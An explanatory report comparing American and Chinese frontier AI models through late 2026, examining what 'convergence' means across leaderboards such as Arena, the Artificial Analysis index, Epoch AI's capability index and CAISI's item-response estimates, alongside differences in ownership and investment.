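# Have American and Chinese frontier AI models converged while their institutions diverge?

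## What is being compared

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable general-purpose AI models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and software agents that write code or do office work with little supervision. American developers led by a wide margin in 2023. By 2026 the best Chinese models scored close to the best American ones on several well-known tests, although the two countries finance and steer the work differently. *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*, a CIW article for investors, claims that the countries are converging on capability while they diverge on "structural indicators that predict long-term leadership".

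The question contains three claims. The first is that Chinese models have caught up with American ones in performance, or nearly. The second is that the two countries' institutions differ, or are drifting further apart. Institutions here are the arrangements that decide who pays for AI, who owns it and who sets its direction (investors, stock markets, ministries, state funds, laws). The third is a forecast that these institutional differences will shape how the models compare in future.

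Each of the three claims can be true without the others. Two countries with identical institutions could reach equal performance, as rival firms within one country do, and Chinese models could be years behind even if the institutions differed enormously. The forecast doesn't depend on parity today, because institutions might determine performance over the next five years whether the present gap is zero or eight months. It could even hold for two countries with similar institutions if it is read as a conditional ("if the institutions differ, performance will follow"). The claims about performance and institutions could also both be right and the forecast wrong, if something the two countries share, such as published research, drives progress in both.

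The forecast is also the hardest claim to support. Tests provide evidence about performance, and financial records provide evidence about institutions, but a prediction needs some account of how institutions affect performance. CIW cites private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States in 2025 against $12.4 billion in China, and adds that Chinese state funds complicate the comparison. Those figures establish a difference in one kind of funding, but they don't show that the difference predicts leadership. Chinese models gained ground during the years when their makers had less private money, which counts slightly against that prediction. Either institutions matter less than the forecast implies, or their effects are delayed, or the tests don't detect them.

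### The basic terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. The date matters because a model that was at the frontier in 2023 is now far behind it.

A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model produces good outputs. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download and run on their own machines. A closed model stays on the developer's computers, and customers reach it through an app or a paid connection. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash is a typical open release. Businesses may download it and use it commercially under the MIT License, one of the most permissive software licences (Franzen 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts*). Developers usually keep their training data to themselves, even when they publish the weights. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional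 commission, found that most Chinese labs publish their weights. The leading American labs keep their best models closed, but exceptions to this pattern have become more important.

*Computing power*, or "compute", is the capacity of the AI chips available to train and run models. Training uses a great deal of compute at once, while answering users' requests uses a little each time, which adds up. A model's size is only a rough guide to how much compute it needs, because many current models use just a fraction of their parameters for any one request. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters, but according to DeepSeek (2026), only 8 billion are active when it processes input and 16 billion when it generates output.

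*Export controls* are US rules meant to limit Chinese computing power by restricting the sale or remote supply to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Some restricted chips still reach China. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* describes extensive networks that smuggle those made by the American company Nvidia.

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model many questions, then trains a second model to produce similar answers. Labs routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but doing it with a competitor's model is controversial. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese labs of distilling American models through millions of exchanges. If this is true, part of the Chinese progress is a by-product of American progress.

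A *benchmark* is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred programming problems that a model either solves or doesn't. Scores depend on the model, but also on the software around it, the time allowed and who runs the test. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% on a coding benchmark called Terminal-Bench 4.0. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that the same model scored 59.6% on it in Alibaba's charts three weeks later. The difference of about seven points is larger than many of the leads that companies announce.

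### The developers

Most of the comparison covers ten companies. The table lists their owners and their leading models at the start of December 2026.

| Developer | Owner | Leading model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (US) | A nonprofit foundation controls it; Microsoft and other investors hold shares | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Anthropic (US) | Founders, staff and investors, including Amazon and Google | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 |
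| Google (US) | Alphabet, a publicly traded company | Gemini 4 |
| xAI (US) | SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company | Grok 4.8 |
| DeepSeek (China) | Its founder, the hedge-fund manager Liang Wenfeng | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
| Moonshot AI (China) | Founders and private investors, including Alibaba | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu | Shareholders on the Hong Kong exchange | GLM-5.4 |
| Alibaba (China) | Shareholders in New York and Hong Kong | Qwen4-Max |
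| ByteDance (China) | Founders, staff and private investors | Seed 2.1 |
| MiniMax (China) | Shareholders on the Hong Kong exchange | MiniMax M series |

None of the ten is a state-owned enterprise, so anyone who contrasts American private capital with Chinese state policy has to look for the state's role in something other than ownership.

DeepSeek's leading model, V4.1-Flash, is the smallest of a new family. It did well enough that in September the company began phasing out its previous flagship, V4-Pro, and sending those customers' requests to V4.1-Flash until a larger V4.1-Pro is ready. Z.ai added GLM-5.4 to its subscription service for programmers on 23 November, before publishing benchmark results or the model's size, as described in TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). A larger model, with 3 trillion parameters, may follow in December,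 according to a brief in Yicai's *AI进化速递* (2026).

Two of the largest Chinese companies keep their best models closed. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reports that Alibaba, which had published the weights of earlier flagships, withheld those of Qwen4-Max and promised only smaller open versions. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, released Seed 2.1 in June. News items collected on DoNews' *字节Seed* page report that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, opposes distillation and wants proprietary models built entirely in-house, even if that slows progress. Comparing open with closed models is therefore not quite the same as comparing China with the United States.

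### From GPT-4 to the end of 2026

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese developer matched it in independent tests that year. Chinese labs narrowed the gap during 2024, mostly with little notice abroad.

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, an approach OpenAI had introduced a few months earlier. R1 cost less than similar American models and shook stock markets around the world (Associated Press, *As the world debates the risks of AI*, ABC News, 2026). Investors had assumed that a lead in chips and money would produce a lasting lead in models. After R1, DeepSeek released a series of updates and previewed its next big model, V4, on 24 April 2026 (DeepSeek, 2026).

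Releases then came much faster. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Z.ai released GLM-5.2. *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model* (Shen, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 was the first Chinese model to reach the global top three on a major benchmark. On 16 July Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. Artificial Analysis, which combines many benchmarks into a single index, ranked it third in the world, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3 cost less than either, and Moonshot promised to publish its weights within two weeks. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quotes the policy analyst Ryan Fedasiuk, who put the remaining gap at "a matter of weeks".

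By mid-September Kimi K3 had slipped to ninth on the same index, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. Chinese labs had also kept releasing models. Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max (AsiaOne, *Alibaba unveils its most capable AI model to date*, 2026) on 3 August, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed the same month. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash on 10 September, though Franzen judged that the early outside evidence pointed to good value for money rather than a clear lead in intelligence.

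On 23 October Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with much more of the training that follows a model's initial training on text. Artificial Analysis scored it at 55. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that this put it ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, all at 53, and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max came out on 16 November and GLM-5.4 a week later. OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was on sale by early December.

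Between July and October, Moonshot's highest-ranked model went from third to ninth to second. A judgment about convergence based on any one of those months would have reflected which labs had recently released a model.

### What "converged" can mean

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), concluded in April that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely". A few weeks earlier, Caixin Global's *The US-China AI Competition Has Entered Deep Waters* (2026) had given the United States a lead of roughly seven months. Both can be true, because Stanford compared the models' scores while Caixin estimated the lead in time, and a small difference in scores can correspond to a lead of many months.

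In the most literal sense, convergence means that the best model from each country gets about the same score on a given test on a given date. This is easy to check, but readers can infer too much from it because the result applies only to that test and date.

Other people mean that the lag is shrinking. The lag is the time between the release of an American model and the release of the first Chinese model that matches it on a given measure. If Chinese developers once needed a year to match a new American model and now need three months, they are converging in this sense even if they never draw level. Establishing it takes several rounds of releases. (It is also a lag in products, not necessarily in laboratories. Developers have models running internally before they sell them, and nothing guarantees that both countries hold them back for equally long.)

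The weakest sense of convergence is a constant lag, in which Chinese labs match each American advance after about the same delay. Whether this counts as convergence is debatable, since the gap may never close. Caixin Global's *America and China's Two-Track AI Race* (2025) describes something close to this as a new normal, in which Chinese firms quickly replicate American breakthroughs. A constant lag is still a substantive finding, because it means that Chinese models are improving as fast as American ones did at the same level, which isn't what one would expect if export controls were steadily depriving Chinese labs of chips.

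Some arithmetic shows how easily these come apart. Let *U*(*t*) be the best American score in month *t* and *C*(*t*) the best Chinese score. A lag of *L* months means that *C*(*t*) = *U*(*t* − *L*). If American scores rise by *g* points a month, the gap in points is then *g* × *L*. Suppose the lag is seven months throughout:

- When scores rise by 2 points a month, the Chinese model trails by 14 points.
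- When progress speeds up to 4 points a month, it trails by 28, and China seems to be falling behind.
- When the test is nearly exhausted and scores creep up by half a point a month, it trails by 3.5, and China seems to have caught up.

The lag did not change in any of these examples. A constant gap can also hide a real gain by the follower. If the lag halves while the pace of progress doubles, the gap stays at 14 points. These numbers are invented, but real scores have the same problem. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in April that the best open-weight models, including DeepSeek's, were 3 to 6 points behind the best closed ones, compared with about 13 points a year before. The gap in scores shrank, but whether the lag did too depends on how fast the index was moving at each date.

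### Different, or growing further apart

The institutional claim is similarly ambiguous. Data from one date can show that two systems differ, but showing that they are diverging requires the same indicator on at least two dates. The widely quoted investment figures cover only 2025. American private investment was 23 times the Chinese total that year, but the gap could be growing or shrinking.

Accounts of the contrast often treat difference as divergence. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* explains that Chinese policymakers and companies concentrate on efficiency, adoption and AI in physical machines, partly because chips and capital are scarce and partly because Beijing favors this approach. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* examines more basic differences in the design of industrial policy (deliberate state action to build up chosen industries) and the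 depth of capital markets. Both describe differences that could exist without the two systems growing further apart.

There are also signs that the institutions are converging. The newsletter writer aiproem argues in *AI Strategy Convergence* that each country is adopting the other's former priority, with American firms paying more attention to spreading the technology and Chinese firms to frontier research. *Beyond the AI Cold War*, from the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, accepts that the contrast between a free market and state control holds some truth at the national level, but finds cities and regions in both countries arriving at similar policies. Alibaba's decision to close its flagship model is a small corporate example, since it makes the company more like OpenAI in this respect.

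The forecast could come true without the institutions diverging, because a constant difference between them can have effects that build up. For example, one country could add more chips than the other every year under rules that never change. Divergence also wouldn't be enough by itself, since institutions can grow less alike in ways that don't affect how good their countries' models are.

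## The view that the gap has effectively closed

The best-known statement of this view is in Stanford HAI's AI Index, which concluded that the gap had "effectively closed". Stanford based this on two ratings from Arena, a public leaderboard that rates models by people's votes between two anonymous answers. In March 2026 the top American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 1,503, and the top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview, scored 1,464. Stanford put the 39-point difference at 2.7%.

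The gap on the same leaderboard was much larger in May 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*. By February 2025, DeepSeek-R1 had reached 1,400, five points below OpenAI's o1. The gap has fluctuated since then but stayed small.

Stanford also found that American and Chinese models had traded places at the top several times since early 2025. Its published figures don't fully support that wording. Stanford writes that DeepSeek briefly surpassed the best American systems in February 2025, but Stanford's own numbers for that month put DeepSeek's R1 five points behind. Differences that small are mostly noise. CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena*, which reproduces the leaderboard, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a margin of error of six points either way. It is safer to say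 that the two countries' best models were level for a while.

### How Arena turns votes into ratings

A visitor to Arena types a question, and two models answer it side by side without their names. The visitor votes for the better answer, and only then does Arena reveal which models wrote them. Arena feeds the votes into a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives every AI model a single number for its strength and picks the numbers that best account for all the votes together. It then repeats the calculation on random resamples of the votes to find out how uncertain each rating is. (Stanford used the version of the ratings that corrects for style, so that a model gains nothing from long or heavily formatted answers.)

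The results are on the same kind of scale as chess ratings, known as Elo ratings. If one model is *d* points above another, the probability that a voter prefers it, leaving ties aside, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

The 39-point gap in March 2026 means that voters would prefer Claude Opus 4.6 to ByteDance's model about 56% of the time, where 50% would indicate no preference. With the gap of 300 points or more in 2023, they would have preferred the best American model to the best Chinese one at least 85% of the time.

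That is a much better argument for convergence than the 2.7% lead, which means very little. The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, and the zero point is arbitrary. Arena could subtract 1,000 from every rating without changing any prediction. The two models would then have 503 and 464 points, and the same 39-point lead would be about 8%. If Arena added 1,000 instead, the lead would be 1.6%.

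The spread among American companies also supports this view. OpenAI's best model had 1,481 points in March, 22 fewer than Anthropic's, and ByteDance's was 17 points below OpenAI's. Few people would have said that OpenAI had dropped out of the frontier. If the frontier is a group of companies rather than the single top model, ByteDance was at the edge of it. Stanford considered the convergence especially notable because the models came from such different institutional settings.

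### Arena at the end of 2026

Eight months later, the gap on Arena was about the same size. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November, with 1,527 points. American models took the top fifteen places, and the fifteenth had 1,493 points. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi, had 1,481. The best Chinese model must therefore have trailed Gemini by 34 to 46 points, which corresponds to a win rate of 55 to 57% for Gemini.

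So the two countries' models improved at about the same pace between March and November. But Claude Opus 4.6 was still on the leaderboard in November with the same 1,503 points as in March, and no Chinese model had reached that score. Although the gap in votes looks trivial, Chinese models were at least eight months behind, which counts against the view that the gap has closed.

Another detail suggests that these ratings should not be given too much weight in either direction. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest model, had 1,502 points, one fewer than Opus 4.6. It is far more plausible that the questions people ask on this board no longer bring out Anthropic's progress than that the company had made none since the start of the year, because Arena describes the board as a ranking for "everyday chat". OpenAI, whose models do very well on tests of professional work, had no model in the top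 fifteen.

### Bloomberg Intelligence's percentages

Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial news company's research arm, has produced the figures that most encourage the idea of a closing gap. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports that it put the Chinese shortfall at 10 to 15% on average over the preceding year, then at 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that the shortfall had fallen to about 3% by October and links the latest fall to DeepSeek's release of V4.1-Flash in September.

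What the percentage measures is less clear. The Next Web links it to LiveBench, a benchmark that marks models' answers against known solutions, but neither outlet gives the formula. If Bloomberg Intelligence compares LiveBench scores, its percentages are more meaningful than Stanford's, because a score of zero on such a test means the model got nothing right. Even so, a small percentage gap in scores can correspond to a larger percentage gap in errors. If the American model scores 80 out of 100 and the Chinese model scores 77.6, the Chinese model's score is 3% lower, but it makes 12% more errors.

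The role of V4.1-Flash is also a reason for caution. In early November an updated version trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by 12 to 28 points in the six fields of work that Artificial Analysis scores. The Bloomberg series presumably depends on tests that suit DeepSeek's model unusually well. The series' direction is believable up to the summer, when other measures were moving the same way, but the 3% deserves little weight.

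Such trends also do not always continue. In Stanford's figures, the best open-weight model was 174 Arena points behind the best closed one in May 2023 and only 7 behind in August 2024, but the gap had widened again to 49 points by March 2026.

### Kimi K3 and the Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis runs tests itself instead of collecting votes. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine evaluations in the current index. Office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning each make up a quarter of the score. The tasks include physics problems, changes to real open-source software, and business projects that run over several simulated weeks and come with thousands of files. The tests are mainly in English, which may lower Chinese models' scores.

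The most dramatic evidence for convergence in 2026 came from this index. In mid-June the two leading open-weight models, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and MiniMax M3, both Chinese, each scored 44, against 60 for Claude Fable 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A month later Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57, while Fable 5 was still at 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was at 59.

K3 scored 13 points higher than Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K2.6, with gains in work that matters to paying customers. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that K3 gained 732 Elo points over K2.6 on its office-projects test, where only Fable 5 did better. That test is private, so Moonshot could not have simply trained on the questions. K3 also ranked first, with 53%, on a test of automating routine tasks across business software. However, its hallucination rate, which measures how readily a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the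 right one, rose from 39% to 51%.

By August, a second Chinese lab, Z.ai, had matched Moonshot. Techmeme's *Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with max reasoning scores 60* reports Artificial Analysis' scores from that month, with GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 tied at 60, behind Claude Opus 5 at 63 and Fable 5 at 62. Both Chinese labs were three points behind the best American model. This was probably the high point for the view that the gap had closed.

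Artificial Analysis then made the index harder in stages, and the gaps changed even between models that had stayed the same. The table shows how the gap changed for two such pairs.

| Models compared | Earlier version of the index | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 | 60 and 57 (July) | 50 and 44 (September) |
| GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro | 53 and 55 (October) | 57 and 46 or 47 (version 5) |

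In the September revision, Artificial Analysis added a harder test of command-line work and replaced a banking test with the business-software test on which K3 had done so well in July. It also raised the weight of evaluations with private questions or answers from 40% to 45%. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs Kimi K3*, the new scores put K3 six points behind Fable 5, up from three in July, and nine behind the new American leaders.

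The second pair is more striking because a Chinese lead of two points became a deficit of about ten. Artificial Analysis released version 5 of the index on 27 October, four days after the launch of Kimi K3.1 Pro. On that version, GPT-6 Astra has 57 points (Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*), while K3.1 Pro has 47 points in one snapshot of the company's Kimi page (Artificial Analysis' *Kimi*, in Chinese) and 46 in another (the Japanese edition). OpenAI has since replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon entered version 5 in first place, so K3.1 Pro is probably more than ten points behind the frontier.

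A defender of the closed-gap view can fairly answer that any version of an index is a choice of tests, and that K3.1 Pro came second on the tests in use when it appeared. But the newer version contains more of the long, difficult work that the leading labs are trying to automate, so it would be odd to prefer the older one just because its result was closer.

The gap also varies widely by type of work. Artificial Analysis groups its tests into scores for six professional fields. In early November, Claude Opus 5.5 led the listed models in every field, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best of the Chinese ones.

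| Field | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gap | Next-best Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy and operations | 61 | 58 | 3 | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, 49 |
| Finance and accounting | 59 | 53 | 6 | Qwen3.8-Max, 45 |
| Medicine and health care | 58 | 52 | 6 | Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, 41 |
| Law | 58 | 49 | 9 | Qwen3.8-Max, 41 |
| Economics | 62 | 51 | 11 | Qwen3.8-Max, 44 |
| Engineering | 65 | 50 | 15 | Qwen3.8-Max, 39 |

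Moonshot comes out of this rather well. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat xAI's Grok 4.7 in all six fields, so it would be wrong to picture every American lab ahead of every Chinese one. But the next Chinese model was another 7 to 11 points down, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all had models ahead of Kimi. At that moment "China" near the frontier meant one company. (Alibaba's Qwen4-Max and Z.ai's GLM-5.4 came out later in the month and may have changed this.)

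### Whether votes track difficult work

Critics of the Arena evidence object that voters' preferences may not reflect how well models do difficult work. Most people ask chatbots fairly easy questions, and two models that both answer an easy question well will split the votes, even if they differ greatly on harder ones.

The 56% win rate in March is compatible with a slight American advantage on every question, but also with a complete advantage on a small share of them. Suppose 88% of the questions are easy and voters divide evenly on them, while the American model wins every time on the hard 12%. Its overall win rate is then half of 88% plus all of 12%, which is 56%. A company that wants a model for the hard questions would care very much which kind of advantage the American model has.

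Hard coding tests suggest that the worry is justified. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 50.6% and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 16.7% on 60 tasks that require a senior engineer's judgment, such as choosing an architecture or spotting a hidden risk. Arena's rankings would not lead a reader to expect a gap that large. Yet Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which was second on Arena's November board, scored just 16.1%, and Meta's Muse Wonder did no better. The results count against Arena as a guide to difficult work, but they don't show a general American lead. Anthropic and OpenAI were well ahead, while the best Chinese models were level with Google's and Meta's.

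Stanford raises a different doubt about Arena, citing a 2025 analysis in which Singh and colleagues argued that developers can test variants of a model privately and that access to Arena-style data improves a model's standing. A high rating may therefore partly reflect adaptation to Arena. Labs in both countries could do this, so it is unclear which way it would bias the comparison.

People who take Arena seriously reply that users choose models on those grounds. If most people can barely tell two models apart in use, then for most purposes the gap has closed, whatever the models score on a physics test. They can add that Arena also covers professional work, since about a third of the votes on the November board fall into its category for software and IT services. Arena also ranks models separately on long tasks that they carry out as agents. In June, GLM-5.2 was tenth on that leaderboard,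 close to Claude Opus 4.8 with its reasoning mode switched off, according to an Arena post collected by Backlist (2026).

Developers' usage partly supports the reply. China Daily reports that in the thirty days to early October, V4.1-Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. It processed about 85 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). GLM-5.3-Flash was third, and models from Tencent and Xiaomi were also in the top ten.

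Price explains much of this, though. Six of the ten models that Arena lists as offering the best rating for their cost are Chinese, and it describes one, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, as nearly at the frontier for a tenth of the price. Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) summarises an August Bloomberg analysis, which found that the top American systems were still more capable on benchmarks but that Chinese labs were winning customers around the world because they charged less. Someone who buys a model at a tenth of the price has judged it good enough, not necessarily equal. Users' choices are therefore good evidence that Chinese models suffice for much ordinary work, but weak evidence about other work.

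Some prominent Chinese supporters of the view make a similar distinction. Zhang Yaqin, who founded Tsinghua University's institute for AI industry research, places Chinese models in the global top tier but allows for a gap of two or three months. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of a Chinese government research academy for information technology, told China Daily that Chinese models were broadly comparable with the best foreign ones in basic capabilities and sometimes better in Chinese. He also said they were weaker in more demanding reasoning and in using tools. That assessment is much more consistent with the 15-point deficit in engineering than with a gap of 3%.

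## The view that Chinese models remain several months behind

People who think that Chinese models still trail usually measure the lag in months rather than test points. A point on one test doesn't mean the same thing as a point on another, so a 3% shortfall is hard to compare with a 15-point deficit. Most of the evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models.

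### Epoch AI's seven months

Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months. The lag ranged from four to fourteen months.

These figures are based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale built from many benchmarks. For each benchmark, a statistical model estimates how capable an AI model must be to score 50% and how steeply scores rise around that level. It then finds the rating for each AI model that best accounts for all its scores. Hard benchmarks provide more information about strong models than easy ones do, and models tested on different sets of benchmarks can still be compared if the sets overlap enough. Epoch AI explains that the units are arbitrary (Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150), but that a ten-point difference should mean the same anywhere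 on the scale.

To convert points to months, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model available on each day and finds the last date on which the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag is the number of days since that date. The longest lag was behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model passed until May 2024.

A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a Chinese lab releases a better model. The average therefore includes the waiting time between Chinese releases, which makes it slightly longer than the lag found by comparing release dates.

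### The lag in 2026

In Epoch AI's scores, based on its data of 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 ranked first with 162.5 points. Kimi K3 was the highest-scoring Chinese model with 157.3, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max had 156.4. The American frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models in September 2024, so the gap of about five points between Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 equals a little over four months of American progress.

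The same scores can be used to check whether the lag has been shrinking. The table below lists every American model that set a record from September 2024 onwards, with the first Chinese model to equal or beat its score.

| American model | Released | First Chinese model to match it | Released | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 7.2 |
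| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 3.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 9.4 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 7.1 |
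| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | None scored by 1 September | | 5.9 and counting |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | None scored by 1 September | | 4.3 and counting |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | None scored by 1 September | | 2.8 and counting |

The ten completed lags average 6.5 months. The first five average 6.5 months and so do the last five. On this measure Chinese labs kept pace for two years without gaining, which is convergence only in the weakest sense, that of a constant lag. (The average is probably slightly too low, because it leaves out the last three American models, which no Chinese model had matched.)

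The lags in individual rows are less reliable than the average, because a small difference in score can change a lag by months. For example, Kimi K2 Thinking came within a point of o3 in November 2025. If that counts as a match, as it does under Epoch's one-point allowance, the lag for o3 falls from 9.4 months to 6.7.

Kimi K3 is an even better example. By the day-by-day method, it was 4.4 months behind when Moonshot announced it, because it scored 1.2 points below GPT-5.4 Pro. If it had scored a quarter of a point higher, it would have counted as level with GPT-5.4 Pro, and its lag would have been 2.8 months. The 90% confidence interval for K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7, so a quarter of a point is well within the margin of error. The data are therefore not precise enough to give a single model's lag to the nearest month.

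Some of the narrowing that followed K3's release also came from a lull in American progress, at least as this index measures it. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Opus 5, both released in July, beat the score that Fable 5 had set in June. If the frontier had stayed on its trend, it would have been about two points higher by mid-August.

It is unclear how much a five-point gap matters in practice. According to Epoch AI, when the index was launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the evaluator METR, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes in half of its attempts. If that relation still holds, Fable 5 could handle tasks about twice as long as Kimi K3 can.

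The index may also make Chinese models look closer to the frontier than they are. Epoch AI gives two reasons in a related study of open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese. Open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. And the leading closed labs don't always release their best models, so the index can't include them. Epoch AI estimated that open models were four months behind between January and May 2026, or six if a model had to beat its predecessor's score outright instead of coming within statistical range of it. The average gap was 8 points, compared with 5 after K3.

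### How CAISI estimates ability

CAISI (2026) uses item response theory, a method from school examinations that estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together from the pupils' answers. CAISI treats AI models as the pupils and benchmark tasks as the questions.

Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The probability that the model succeeds at the task is

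σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If a model's ability, θ, equals the difficulty, δ, it has an even chance of success. That chance approaches 100% as θ rises above δ and zero as θ falls below it. A computer then searches for the values of θ and δ that best fit the record of successes and failures. In the spring of 2026 that record covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI gave each field equal weight.

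The formula is easier to interpret as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model's odds on a task are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty δ cancels out, so the ratio of their odds is e^(θ₁ − θ₂) however hard the task is. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the scale for reporting these differences in ability, on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten.

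DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released one day earlier, scored 1,260. The 460 points between them correspond to 10^(460/400), or odds about 14 times as good. (Both scores have a margin of error of 28 points, so anything from 11 to 18 is reasonable.)

GPT-5.5's 14-fold advantage in the odds of success can look trivial or large, depending on how hard the task is. On a task where V4 Pro has a 90% chance of success, GPT-5.5 has a 99% chance, and few users would notice the difference. Where V4 Pro has a 50% chance, GPT-5.5 has 93%, and where V4 Pro has only a 10% chance, GPT-5.5 has 61%.

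V4 Pro was nearly level with GPT-5.5 in mathematics but far behind in cybersecurity. Because the method describes each model with a single number, the factor of 14 is an average over these quite different gaps.

CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind, because it performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, two months after V4 Pro, was somewhat less far behind. CAISI found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old at the time.

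Earlier evaluations gave a similar result. CAISI (2025) tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and judged it the most capable Chinese model to date. It still did worse than Claude Opus 4, then more than five months old, on software engineering and agentic cybersecurity tasks, although it beat Opus 4 in mathematics.

These lags are for particular models, and China's overall lag may be shorter. On Epoch's scale, V4 Pro trailed two other Chinese models in April, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, by more than a point each. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May, also scored above GLM-5.2. The eight-month figure is best read as DeepSeek's lag, with China's a month or two shorter.

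### Kimi K3's cyber scores

Kimi K3 had the strongest claim to have caught up, so its results on government tests matter more than those of earlier models. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested the model together in July 2026, but the available assessment covers only cybersecurity.

On ExploitBench, a public test of 41 tasks, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. The best American models averaged 76%, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, a summary of a newspaper report. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, the average step reached was 17 for K3, 11 for GLM-5.2, and 28.5 for the most capable American models.

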